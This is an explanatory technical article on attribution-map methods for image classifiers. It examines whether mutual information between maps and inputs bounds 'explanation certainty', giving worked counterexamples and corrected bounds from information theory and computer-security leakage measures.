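# Mutual information between explanations and inputs: explanation certainty and faithfulness

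## What are attribution maps, mutual information and faithfulness?

An attribution map scores each part of an input by how much it mattered to a machine-learning model's output. For an image classifier, the map is an array with one score per pixel, which software usually displays as a heatmap over the photograph. For a loan application, it is a short list of scores for items such as income and length of credit history. Developers use these maps to find out why a model went wrong. Lenders may come to use them too. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that uses such scores to pick the reasons US law requires a lender to give a refused applicant.

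These uses depend on the map being right about the model, but nobody has a known correct map to compare it with. *Sampling Matters in Explanations* (Róisín Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2025) proposes a substitute from information theory, which is to prefer maps that have higher mutual information with the image they explain. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Judging the proposal requires knowing how people compute the maps, what the information is about, and what it would mean for a map to be right.

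### Five attribution methods on one small model

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines an attribution method as a function that takes a model f and an input x with d features and returns d scores, one for each feature's contribution to the prediction f(x). The paper also points out that with d unknown scores and only one prediction, infinitely many maps fit, so every method has to add an assumption that picks one.

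A model with two features is enough to illustrate those assumptions. The running example in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, and the output to explain here is f(3, 2) = 6.

The simplest of the five methods is the **plain gradient**:

Zᵢ = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivate using the gradient as an attribution map with a linear model, where the size of a feature's weight gives its importance. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the gradient. For the product model the gradient is (x₂, x₁), so the scores are (2, 3). A tiny increase in the second feature therefore raises the output by three times as much.

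The gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of x, which can be misleading. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-feature example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU returns its argument if positive and zero otherwise. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays constant. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the map assigns zero attribution to the only feature.

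**Input times gradient** multiplies each slope by the feature's value:

Zᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) justifies multiplying the gradient by the input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. On the product model, this gives scores of (6, 6). Each score is correct on its own, since setting either feature to zero removes all 6 units of output, but they add up to 12, twice the actual output. Multiplying by the input also has an effect that matters for any measure of information. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues warn in *SmoothGrad* (2017) that a black-and-white edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the map even where the gradients have none, and that a pixel with value zero can never appear in the map, however much the model relies on it.

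Their own method, **SmoothGrad**, deals with a different defect. The gradient of a deep network can fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person, so they add random noise to the image n times and average the gradients:

Z = (1/n) · Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from a normal distribution N(0, σ²)

In their experiments, noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked best by eye, and using more than 50 samples changed little. On the product model, the noise cancels out and the average tends to the plain gradient, (2, 3). Róisín Luo and colleagues study the wider family of methods that average gradients over several images derived from the input, which they call gradient integration. They average the absolute values of the gradients, which gives about (2.33, 3.12) on the product model with noise of standard deviation 2. Sarpong and Commey note that the signed average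 is exactly the gradient of a smoothed copy of the model, while the absolute average is not the gradient of any smoothed copy.

**Integrated Gradients**, the proposal of Sundararajan and colleagues, also averages gradients, but along a straight line from a baseline x′ (for images, often an all-black picture) to the input:

Zᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With the baseline (0, 0), the product model's scores are (3, 3). They now sum to f(x) − f(x′) = 6, a property called completeness, which holds for every model smooth enough to integrate. The method also corrects the score in the flat ReLU example, because the line from 0 to 2 crosses the slope and the feature gets its full credit of 1. However, the scores depend on the baseline. With the baseline (3, 0), only the second feature changes along the line, so the scores for the same prediction are (0, 6).

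**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Write v(S) for the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. The score of feature i is its average effect on joining, over all the orders in which features could arrive:

Zᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all sets S without i

In the product model, with zero standing for absence, whichever feature is added first contributes nothing and the second contributes 6, so each averages 3. Integrated Gradients gives the same result here, but the two methods can disagree. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, Sundararajan and colleagues show that Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley calculation splits it evenly. They concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. The Shapley calculation also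 needs a rule for what "absent" means in a real model. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use the model's expected output given the features that are present, and in practice often simplify by treating the features as independent.

So a single prediction of a trivial model has four different maps, (2, 3), (6, 6), (3, 3) and (0, 6), all computed correctly. Methods also disagree at larger scale. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

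### Entropy and mutual information

The input X is a random draw from a data distribution, such as the photographs in a dataset, while the trained model f is fixed. The attribution map Z is then a function of X. If the method adds noise, as SmoothGrad does with a finite number of samples, Z also depends on that noise. The model output Ŷ = f(X) is also a function of X, and may differ from the true label.

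Entropy measures the average uncertainty about X before anyone looks at the map:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Base-2 logarithms give values in bits and natural logarithms give values in nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. If a dataset holds just two equally likely images, A and B, then H(X) is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin flip.

Conditional entropy, H(X|Z), is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing the map. Mutual information is the difference:

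I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z)

If images A and B always produce different maps, the map identifies the image, so H(X|Z) is 0 and I(X;Z) is 1 bit. If they always produce the same map, I(X;Z) is 0. If a noisy method returns the map typical of the wrong image one time in ten, a viewer who sees the A-type map should give A a probability of 0.9. The remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so the map carries 0.53 bits about the image.

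For continuous quantities, an integral replaces the sum, and the result is called differential entropy. Unlike discrete entropy, it can be negative. For example, a number distributed uniformly between 0 and ½ has a differential entropy of −1 bit. Mutual information is never negative, whether the quantities are discrete or continuous.

The data-processing inequality limits what anyone can do with a map afterwards. If W depends on X only through Z, then

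I(X;W) ≤ I(X;Z)

Blurring a map, thresholding it or rounding its scores cannot add information about the image. If a faulty display in the two-image example swaps the two maps one time in ten, independently of everything else, the viewer sees the right type of map 82 per cent of the time, and the information falls from 0.53 to 0.32 bits.

An attribution map can hold more information about the input than the model's output does. The data processing inequality would rule this out if the map were computed from the output alone, but attribution methods use both the input and the model. Suppose the two features of the product model are independent fair coin flips, 0 or 1, so that X has four equally likely values and 2 bits of entropy. The output is 1 only when both features are 1, and it carries 0.81 bits about X. Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline returns (½, ½) in that case and (0, 0)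 otherwise, so it also carries 0.81 bits. The plain gradient is (x₂, x₁), which is the input with its entries swapped, so it carries all 2 bits. The gradient therefore carries more than twice as much information about the input as Integrated Gradients, but this doesn't show which method explains the model better.

### Faithfulness and its tests

Shanklin and colleagues define faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour on a particular input. This definition does not specify what an attribution map implies about the model, and each way of testing faithfulness relies on a different interpretation.

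One test deletes the map's top-ranked features and records how far the model's score for its original prediction falls. A large fall counts in the map's favour because the model needed those features. DeYoung and colleagues called this comprehensiveness. *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks* (Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro, 2024) describes a graded version for images. It removes pixels one at a time, starting with the highest attribution, plots the class score as it drops, and takes the area under the curve, with a smaller area indicating a better map.

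The converse test keeps only the top-ranked features and removes the rest. If the score barely falls, those features were sufficient for the prediction. The product model shows that the two tests can give opposite results. If the map selects only x₂, deleting x₂ lowers the output from 6 to 0, the best possible result on the deletion test. But keeping x₂ and zeroing x₁ also gives 0, which is the worst possible result on the converse test.

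A practical weakness of both procedures is that a photograph with holes in it is unlike anything in the model's training data. Wang and colleagues observe that when the score drops, it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from losing important features and how much from damage done by the removal itself.

Infidelity, which *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) introduced, uses the scores as numbers and not just as a ranking. It treats the map as a forecast. For a change δ subtracted from the input, the map predicts that the output will fall by δ·Z, each feature's change times its score, added up. Infidelity is the average squared gap between forecast and fact:

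INFD = E[(δ·Z − (f(x) − f(x − δ)))²]

Lower infidelity is better, and the result depends on which changes to the input are averaged over. The 2019 paper lists several choices, including moving the whole input to a baseline and moving only a subset of features there. In the product model at (3, 2), setting both features to zero lowers the output by 6. The plain gradient (2, 3) predicts a drop of 3·2 + 2·3 = 12, which gives a squared error of 36. Dividing each Integrated Gradients score by the change in its feature gives per-unit rates of (1, 1.5), which predict a drop of exactly 6. If only the first feature is set to zero, the output again falls by 6, but the gradient predicts 6 and Integrated Gradients predicts 3. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders.

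Plausibility is whether a map looks sensible to a person. None of these tests measures it, and people often mistake it for faithfulness. Wang and colleagues recall a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A faithful map for that model highlights the snow, while a map that highlighted the animal's face would look plausible but hide the fault. The same confusion affects tests that check whether the highlighted pixels fall inside a box a person has drawn around the object. Sarpong and Commey point out that a map can score perfectly on such a test while the model relies on something outside the box. Smilkov and colleagues judged SmoothGrad by eye because they had no ground truth, and they acknowledged that the speckled look of raw gradient maps might be a faithful picture of a network that depends on scattered pixels. If so, smoothing makes the map more plausible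 but less faithful.

### Explanation certainty and explanation uncertainty

Róisín Luo and colleagues define explanation certainty as the probability of the input given its explanation, Pr(x|z), for a fixed model and a fixed true category. It measures how well the map identifies the image. In the two-image example, someone who knows the method and sees the A-type map would give image A a probability of 0.9, compared with 0.5 without the map. If the image is A, its explanation certainty is therefore 0.9.

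Explanation certainty is easily confused with explanation uncertainty, which is doubt about the scores themselves. Two models with nearly equal accuracy can yield very different maps. In *But Are You Sure?* (2023), Marx, Park and colleagues address this by constructing a set of explanations guaranteed to contain, with a chosen probability such as 95 per cent, the explanation that the best available model would give, even though nobody knows which model that is. In one test, they trained neural networks on 10, 100 and 1,000 handwritten digits and explained each network's prediction for the same image of a "2". For every pixel they computed the gap between the highest and lowest plausible score, and the gaps narrowed as the training data grew. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro assess similar uncertainty with simpler methods, such as training several copies of a network from different random starting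 weights and measuring how much each pixel's score varies across the copies.

Explanation certainty measures how well a map identifies the image that produced it, with the model held fixed. Explanation uncertainty, as in these studies, measures how much the map for a given image would change with the model. Both can be high at once. If every photograph in a dataset yields its own distinctive map, explanation certainty is 1, even if a retrained copy of the network would score the pixels quite differently.

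Róisín Luo and colleagues argue that mutual information sets a lower bound on explanation certainty, meaning certainty about the image, and that maximizing this certainty in gradient-averaging methods "can improve the trustworthiness and faithfulness of explanations". On this view, a map that carries more information about the input explains the model better. But I(X;Z) depends only on the joint distribution of images and maps. It has no term for how the output responds when the input changes, which is what deletion, keeping and infidelity all measure. Luo and colleagues compare their method with its rivals by inspecting the maps and estimating the mutual information, without running any of those tests. The step from information to faithfulness therefore rests on their theoretical argument, which begins with the lower bound.

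## How is the lower bound on explanation certainty derived, and does it hold?

The lower bound that Róisín Luo and colleagues put forward is

Pr(x|z) ≥ exp(I(X;Z) − H(X)) = exp(−H(X|Z))

with information in nats. H(X) depends on the images and not on the attribution method. If the bound were true, then, a method whose maps carried more information about the images would guarantee a higher explanation certainty for each of them.

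The bound is false as published. For some images, the probability of the true image given its map falls far below exp(−H(X|Z)). The bound does hold for the average of this probability over all images and maps, but this weaker version guarantees almost nothing for photographs. A method with more mutual information can still identify its images less often.

### The published derivation

The derivation has six numbered equations and works with single pixels. Write xᵢ for a pixel of the image and zⱼ for a score in the map. Equation 1 assumes that pixels are independent draws from one distribution, and then rewrites explanation certainty as a product over every pairing of a pixel with a score:

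Pr(x|z) = ∏ᵢ ∏ⱼ Pr(xᵢ|zⱼ) = exp(Σᵢ Σⱼ log Pr(xᵢ|zⱼ)) ≈ exp(∬ log p(x|z) dx dz)

Róisín Luo and colleagues say they assume independent pixels to simplify the analysis. This assumption is false for photographs, where neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, but the double product is wrong even when the assumption holds. Suppose two independent pixels are each black or white with equal probability, and a map copies each pixel but flips it 10 per cent of the time. When the map shows a given pair of colours, the probability that both are right is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The double product also includes the probability of the first pixel given the second score and of the second pixel given the first score. Each pixel is unrelated to the other's score, so both of these probabilities are 0.5, and the result is 0.2025.

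The product model with two coin-flip features has the same problem. Its plain gradient is the input with the entries swapped, so the map identifies the input with probability 1. But each feature is unrelated to the score in its own position, so those two pairings each contribute a factor of 0.5, and the double product is only 0.25.

The last part of equation 1 replaces the sum with an integral. The sum runs over the pixels of one image and the scores in its map, whereas the integral runs over all the values that a pixel and a score could take. The integral gives every combination of values the same weight, however often that combination occurs. To stand in for the sum, the integral would have to weight each combination by its frequency, p(x,z).

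Equations 2 to 4 are standard: the joint density p(x,z) integrates to 1, and mutual information and entropy have their usual formulas. Equation 5 then brings in the missing weight by multiplying the unweighted integral by 1, in the form of the integral of p(x,z), and merging the two integrals:

∬ log p(x|z) dx dz = ∬ p(x,z) dx dz · ∬ log p(x|z) dx dz ≥ ∬ p(x,z) log p(x|z) dx dz = −H(X|Z)

Taking exponentials gives equation 6, which is the bound. Everything depends on the "≥" sign, which Róisín Luo and colleagues credit to Hölder's inequality.

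Hölder's inequality doesn't give this. For two sequences a and b, Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Hölder inequality* has

|Σ aₛbₛ| ≤ (Σ |aₛ|^p)^(1/p) · (Σ |bₛ|^q)^(1/q), where p > 1 and 1/p + 1/q = 1

and the same holds for integrals. Every term on the right is an absolute value, and the two exponents have to satisfy 1/p + 1/q = 1. Equation 5 uses the plain integrals of both functions, which would need p = q = 1, and it keeps the sign of a logarithm that is often negative.

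For discrete variables, a correct use of Hölder's inequality proves the opposite of equation 5. In the limiting case p = 1, the inequality becomes |Σ aₛbₛ| ≤ (Σ |aₛ|) · max |bₛ|. Let a be the joint probability p(x,z), which sums to 1, and b be log p(x|z). A probability is at most 1, so its logarithm is never positive, and the left side is just H(X|Z). The largest |log p(x|z)| cannot exceed the sum of all of them. Therefore H(X|Z) ≤ −Σ log p(x|z), or

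Σ log p(x|z) ≤ −H(X|Z)

A more direct argument is that each term of the unweighted sum is zero or negative, so multiplying it by a probability can only move it towards zero. The weighted sum is therefore larger.

Densities can exceed 1, so their logarithms can be positive and this argument no longer applies. Suppose pixel values and scores both lie between 0 and 1, a common scaling for images and the one Róisín Luo and colleagues use to display their maps. For any fixed score, the density p(x|z) averages 1 over the unit interval, so the average of its logarithm is at most log 1 = 0. The unweighted integral is therefore at most zero. The weighted integral is −H(X|Z), which is at least zero because no density on the unit interval has positive differential entropy. Equation 5 again has the inequality backwards, unless every pixel value is equally likely at every score, in which case the two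 sides are equal.

The inequality can happen to hold in other units. If pixel values run from 0 to ½, scores run from 0 to 10, and the two are independent and uniform, the left side is 3.47 and the right side is 0.69, even though the map still carries no information. For unbounded variables, the integral may not be finite. When a pixel and its score are jointly normal, log p(x|z) falls without limit as x moves away from its expected value, so the unweighted integral is minus infinity.

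### A one-pixel counterexample

A one-pixel image is enough to check the result. Let X be a pixel that is black or white with equal probability, and let the map Z show its colour, flipped 10 per cent of the time. As in the earlier example with two images and a noisy method, H(X) is 0.693 nats, H(X|Z) is 0.325 nats and I(X;Z) is 0.368 nats.

The claimed lower bound is exp(−0.325) = 0.722. The probability of the true pixel given the map is 0.9 when the map shows the right colour, which satisfies the bound, but only 0.1 when it shows the wrong colour, which is far below the bound.

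The quantity that the derivation substitutes for explanation certainty does even worse. With two colours and two possible map values there are four combinations, and the exponential of the sum of their log probabilities is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0081. If the map never flips the pixel, it identifies the image perfectly, so H(X|Z) is 0 and both the claimed bound and the true explanation certainty are 1. But the two mismatched combinations then have probability zero and a logarithm of minus infinity, so the derivation's left-hand side is 0.

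Even a better derivation couldn't prove the bound for individual images in general. By definition, H(X|Z) is the average of −log Pr(x|z) over all pairs of images and maps. The published bound requires −log Pr(x|z) to be at most H(X|Z) for every pair. Numbers can all be at or below their average only if they are all equal, so the bound holds for every pair only when every image has the same probability given its map. This happens, for example, when each map leaves eight equally likely images. If explanation certainty varies between images, some of them violate the bound. The same argument applies to densities.

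The formula can be read more charitably as an approximation to the certainty of a typical image, if the image has many independent pixels and each score depends only on its own pixel. By the law of large numbers, −log Pr(x|z) is then likely to differ from its average by only a small fraction. With 100 pixels that each flip 10 per cent of the time, the formula gives exp(−32.5), or 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁵. An image with exactly 10 flipped pixels has this probability given its map, and each further flip divides the probability by 9. Even under the simplifying assumptions, about 42 per cent of images have more than 10 flipped pixels, so their certainty falls below the supposed lower bound.

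### The bound that does hold

The average version follows from Jensen's inequality, which says that for a convex function (one whose graph curves upwards) the average of the function is at least the function of the average. The exponential is convex. Let X be discrete, and let Pr(X|Z) stand for the probability that the map gives to the image that actually produced it. Then:

E[Pr(X|Z)] = E[exp(log Pr(X|Z))] ≥ exp(E[log Pr(X|Z)]) = exp(−H(X|Z))

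The first step rewrites a positive number as the exponential of its logarithm, the second applies Jensen's inequality, and the third uses the definition of conditional entropy. The proof doesn't assume independent pixels or restrict the form of the map.

In the one-pixel example, the true pixel has probability 0.9 in nine cases out of ten and 0.1 in the remaining case. The average explanation certainty is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which is above the lower bound of 0.722.

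Suppose someone sees the map and guesses the image at random, choosing each candidate with its probability given the map. Average certainty is how often this guess is right. Always choosing the most probable candidate succeeds at least as often, because for any map that candidate is at least as probable as the true image. Its success rate therefore satisfies the same lower bound. For the single pixel, this strategy succeeds with probability 0.9.

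*Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* (Sason and Verdú, 2017) lists that result for the best guess among existing results, in the form ε ≤ 1 − exp(−H(X|Z)), where ε is the error rate of the best guess. It also lists the bound ε ≤ ½H(X|Z), with entropy in bits, which is tighter when less than one bit of uncertainty remains. For the single pixel, the second bound guarantees a success rate of 0.77 instead of 0.722. Above two bits, this bound is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

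Another result that Sason and Verdú cite, due to Cover and Hart, ties average certainty to the best guess. With M possible images,

1 − 2ε + Mε²/(M − 1) ≤ E[Pr(X|Z)] ≤ 1 − ε

If the best guess is right 90 per cent of the time and there are many possible images, average certainty must lie between 0.81 and 0.9. The two measures are close when identification is nearly perfect, but they can differ by a large factor when correct identification is rare, and the entropy bound can be lower still. In the example with 100 independent pixels, the best guess is right about the whole image with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. The average certainty is 0.82¹⁰⁰, or 2.4 × 10⁻⁹, and the entropy bound is 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁵.

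For photographs, the guarantee is negligible unless the map leaves almost no uncertainty. If 100 bits remain, the bound on average certainty is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. The usual input to ResNet50, a network in Róisín Luo and colleagues' experiments, is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Such an image takes about 1.2 million bits to store uncompressed, so 100 bits is less than 0.01% of the file. A second method that revealed 50 of those 100 bits would raise the bound to 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶. The bound guarantees an average certainty of 0.5 only if at most 1 bit remains, and 0.9 only if at most 0.15 bits remain.

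Róisín Luo and colleagues report mutual information in nats and relative to Integrated Gradients, and they call it the lower bound of explanation certainty. The bound also depends on H(X), for which they give no estimate. Without it, their numbers can show which method has the higher bound, but not whether any bound is distinguishable from zero.

### Continuous pixel values

The proof above treats X as discrete, which is accurate for stored images, since each colour value is usually a whole number from 0 to 255. Róisín Luo and colleagues instead write an image as a list of real numbers. The probability that a continuous variable takes any exact value is normally zero, so Pr(x|z) is not a useful measure there, and a density has to replace it. Jensen's inequality still works when the averages exist:

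E[p(X|Z)] ≥ exp(−h(X|Z))

where h is differential entropy. But neither side is a probability any more. Suppose a map narrows a pixel's brightness to an interval of width 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value inside it equally likely. The density is 100 and the bound is also 100. On a scale from 0 to 255 the same interval has a width of 2.55, and both numbers become 0.39. The map and its mutual information with the pixel haven't changed, but the "certainty" has fallen by a factor of 255.

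The second figure can be read as an approximate probability because brightness levels on the 0 to 255 scale are one unit apart. A density of 0.39 per unit means a chance of roughly 39 per cent of naming the stored level correctly. Multiplying the density by the width of a small interval gives the approximate probability that the pixel lies within it. Explanation certainty for continuous images therefore needs a stated precision, such as the probability of recovering every pixel to the nearest brightness level. Once the pixels are rounded to that precision, X is discrete and the original proof applies.

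### Fano's inequality

Jensen's inequality limits how bad a guess can be. Fano's inequality, which dates from the 1950s, limits how good it can be. If there are M possible images and the best guess has an error rate of ε, then

H(X|Z) ≤ b(ε) + ε log₂(M − 1)

where b(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) is the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. The first term covers the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. The second covers the uncertainty about which of the other M − 1 images is the true one if the guess is wrong. A map that leaves a lot of uncertainty must therefore cause a certain number of errors. For the single pixel, M is 2 and the second term disappears. The remaining 0.469 bits then force an error rate of at least 0.1, which is exactly the true rate.

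With more possibilities, Fano's inequality and Jensen's can leave an enormous gap. Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025), a set of lecture slides, reproduces an example by the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith, who studied how much programs reveal about secret data. A program receives a secret 32-bit number, with all values equally likely, and publishes its last five bits. An observer has 27 bits of uncertainty left. Since b(ε) is never more than 1, Fano's inequality implies that

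ε ≥ (H(X|Z) − 1) / log₂(M − 1) = 26/32 = 0.8125

so the observer guesses correctly at most 18.75 per cent of the time. Jensen's inequality says that the observer succeeds at least once in 2²⁷ attempts, or about one in 134 million. The true success rate equals this lower limit, because the 27 hidden bits are completely unknown. But a different program could leave the same 27 bits of average uncertainty and allow a success rate close to Fano's limit, by revealing the whole number on some occasions and very little on others.

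The gap between Jensen's bound and the actual average certainty can be even larger for photographs. If all possible images of 224 by 224 pixels were equally likely, and a method returned a map that identified the image exactly 99 per cent of the time and a blank map otherwise, the average remaining uncertainty would be 1 per cent of 1.2 million bits, or about 12,000 bits. The bound would then be 2⁻¹²⁰⁰⁰, while the actual average would be 0.99.

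### Average information and the chance of a correct guess

The examples so far show that the bound can be very loose. Róisín Luo and colleagues' argument depends more on whether a method with higher mutual information at least identifies its images more often. Smith showed in 2009 that higher mutual information does not guarantee this. He was criticising the use of mutual information to measure how much information a program leaks, which was then becoming standard in computer security.

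Smith's examples apply directly to attribution if the secret stands for the image and the program's output for the map. The secret is a 16-bit number, with all 65,536 values equally likely. One program outputs the number if it is a multiple of 8 and "1" otherwise. Another outputs the last three bits. For comparison, Smith also considers a program that outputs all but the last three bits. The table gives each program's results, with certainty averaged over all secrets.

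| What the program publishes | Mutual information | Bound on average certainty | Actual average certainty | Average number of guesses needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The number, if it is a multiple of 8 | 2.17 bits | 0.00007 | 0.125 | 25,089 |
| The last three bits | 3 bits | 0.00012 | 0.00012 | 4,096.5 |
| All but the last three bits | 13 bits | 0.125 | 0.125 | 4.5 |

Publishing the last three bits of the secret gives more mutual information and a higher lower bound than publishing the secret only when it is a multiple of 8. Yet the second method lets an observer identify the secret about 1,000 times as often. One number in eight is a multiple of 8, and the output then reveals it completely. Otherwise, 57,344 candidates remain. Mutual information averages the logarithm of the probability, so these many cases with tiny probabilities lower it heavily. They have little effect on average certainty,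 which is the mean of the probability and comes mostly from the cases of complete success.

If a model's output were flat around most images and steep around a few, the plain gradient would be blank for most images and distinctive for the rest. Its explanations could have less mutual information with the inputs than those of a method that gave a crude sketch of every image, and still have a much higher average certainty. Increasing mutual information therefore raises the lower bound on average certainty, but average certainty itself can go down.

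Smith's remedy was to measure the chance of a correct guess directly. He called the success rate of the best first guess "vulnerability", and converted it to bits using min-entropy:

V(X|Z) = E[maxₓ Pr(x|Z)]

H∞(X|Z) = log₂(1 / V(X|Z))

The min-entropy leakage is the drop in min-entropy once the output is seen, H∞(X) − H∞(X|Z). For the single pixel, the success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so the leakage is log₂ 1.8 = 0.85 bits, compared with a mutual information of 0.53 bits. For the secret numbers, min-entropy leakage reverses the order that mutual information gives. The program that reveals only multiples of 8 leaks about 13 bits, and the one that reveals the last three bits leaks 3.

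Min-entropy leakage can also miss differences between programs. It is practically the same, about 13 bits, for a program that publishes its input only when it is a multiple of 8 and for one that publishes all but the input's last three bits. This is because an observer's first guess is right one time in eight in both cases. But an observer of the second program always has just eight candidates left, while an observer of the first usually learns almost nothing. Mutual information distinguishes the two, at 2.17 bits for the first program and 13 for the second.

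The number of guesses needed is another reasonable measure, and its relationship with entropy is also one-sided. Massey (1994) proved that, for a discrete variable with at least 2 bits of entropy, the average number of guesses under the best strategy is at least ¼ · 2^H(X) + 1, so high entropy guarantees a long search on average. But Massey also showed that the average can be arbitrarily large when the entropy is arbitrarily close to zero, because a small probability can be spread over an immense number of values. In the table, publishing the last three bits reveals more than publishing only multiples of 8, whether measured by the number of guesses or by mutual information.

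Later work in computer security made the choice of measure explicit. *Source-level reasoning* (2024) describes a method for annotating programs with "gain-expressions", which specify what an adversary gains from a guess. These cover guessing the secret in one try as well as much more general cases. For attribution maps, the equivalent choice would be whether to measure recovery of the exact image, most of its pixels, or one sensitive detail. A map could help a lot with one of these and little with another. A single figure for mutual information therefore can't show how much of an input people can reconstruct in practice, which has to be tested empirically.

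Explanation certainty corresponds to the demand for the exact image, and for a method without random noise it can be found by counting. Smith showed that when every secret is equally likely and the output depends only on the secret, the best guess succeeds with a probability equal to the number of distinct outputs divided by the number of secrets. Average certainty has the same value, because inputs that share an output are then equally likely. The product model with two coin-flip features has four possible inputs. Integrated Gradients gives two distinct maps for them, so its average certainty is 2/4 = 0.5, above the lower bound of 0.44. The plain gradient gives four distinct maps, so its average certainty is 1. On a finite set of equally likely photographs, any method that gives each photograph a different map also has an average certainty of 1, even if the maps differ only in the last decimal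 place of one score.

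## How can the information between a map and its input be measured?

"Mutual information between an image and its attribution map" can mean two things. Dataset-level information, the I(X;Z) in the bounds on explanation certainty, is measured between whole images and whole maps. Pixel-level information is measured between single pixels and their scores, usually within one image. It is how much knowing a pixel's score reduces uncertainty about its brightness. A few lines of code can compute pixel-level information for any image, but dataset-level information is very hard to estimate for photographs.

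### Pixel-level information in a 16-pixel image

As an example, a 4 by 4 image has a white left half and a black right half, and a map gives each pixel a different score from 1 to 16. The four lowest scores fall on black pixels and the four highest on white ones. Scores 5 to 8 fall on two pixels of each colour, as do scores 9 to 12.

The usual estimate uses a joint histogram, which sorts the scores into bins and counts the pixels of each colour in each bin. With two bins, the counts are:

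| | Scores 1 to 8 | Scores 9 to 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Black pixels | 6 | 2 |
| White pixels | 2 | 6 |

Write n(a,b) for a count in the table, and n(a) and n(b) for its row and column totals. The information is

I = Σ n(a,b)/16 · log₂[16 · n(a,b) / (n(a) · n(b))] = 0.19 bits

The result depends heavily on the number of bins. With four bins, the lowest and highest bins identify the colour and the middle two give no information about it, so the result is 0.5 bits. With 16 bins, each pixel has its own bin and the result is 1 bit, the maximum for a black-and-white pixel. Any map with 16 different scores reaches that maximum, even if the scores are random.

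The number of bins can also reverse a comparison between maps. Suppose an alternating map gives scores 1 to 4 to black pixels, 5 to 8 to white, 9 to 12 to black and 13 to 16 to white. Its mutual information with the input is 0 bits with two bins, less than the original map's 0.19, but 1 bit with four bins, more than the original map's 0.5.

A single extreme score can also change the estimate. If the original map's top score rises from 16 to 1,000 and the scores are split into two bins of equal width, the low bin holds 15 pixels and the high bin holds one. The estimate falls from 0.19 to 0.07 bits, although the ranking of the pixels is the same.

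The histogram also ignores where the pixels are. A map that highlights only the top four white pixels has the same histogram as a map that highlights only the bottom four. Both maps have 0.31 bits of mutual information with the input, even if the model used only one of those regions.

Pixel-level information can be zero when dataset-level information is at its maximum, and vice versa. Suppose all 65,536 black-and-white images of this size are equally likely, and a method returns each image turned by 90 degrees. The map always identifies the image, so the dataset-level information is 16 bits. But turning the half-white image puts its white half on top, so the high scores cover four white and four black pixels, as do the low scores. The pixel-level information is therefore 0. Conversely, if a method returns the same 16 different scores for every image, the dataset-level information is 0, but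 the pixel-level information for the half-white image is 1 bit when measured using a histogram with 16 bins.

### The problem with noiseless maps

Many attribution methods always return the same map for the same image. Once the image is known, no uncertainty about the map remains, so H(Z|X) is 0. For discrete data this means that

I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X) = H(Z)

The information is then the entropy of the maps. If a dataset has N equally likely images and every image has a different map, this entropy is log N for every method. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) makes the same point about the hidden layers of neural networks. With enough numerical precision, every input puts a layer in a unique state, so the layer's entropy is the logarithm of the dataset's size.

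For continuous data, the information between a map and its input is usually infinite. Suppose a pixel's brightness is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and the map copies it. Keeping one decimal place of the copied value gives 3.3 bits of information about the pixel, and keeping two gives 6.6 bits. Every further digit adds another 3.3 bits, so the information grows without limit.

The plain gradient of a ReLU network is an exception if the explained output is a raw class score rather than a probability. Such a network is linear within each of finitely many regions, so its gradient takes finitely many values and has finite entropy. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the input, which makes the attribution scores continuous again.

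A finite estimate for a noiseless continuous map therefore reflects something the researcher added, such as bins or noise. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this for hidden layers by estimating the information between 4,096 inputs and a network's layers during training. The true value was constant at ln 4096, or 8.3 nats. The estimates changed during training when the bins were large, and converged to 8.3 only when the bins were small. The binned estimates were measuring how tightly the layer's states clustered. A review, *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), calls estimating this information in a noiseless network "problematic, if not futile". For attribution maps, a binned estimate would measure how far apart the maps are relative to the bin width.

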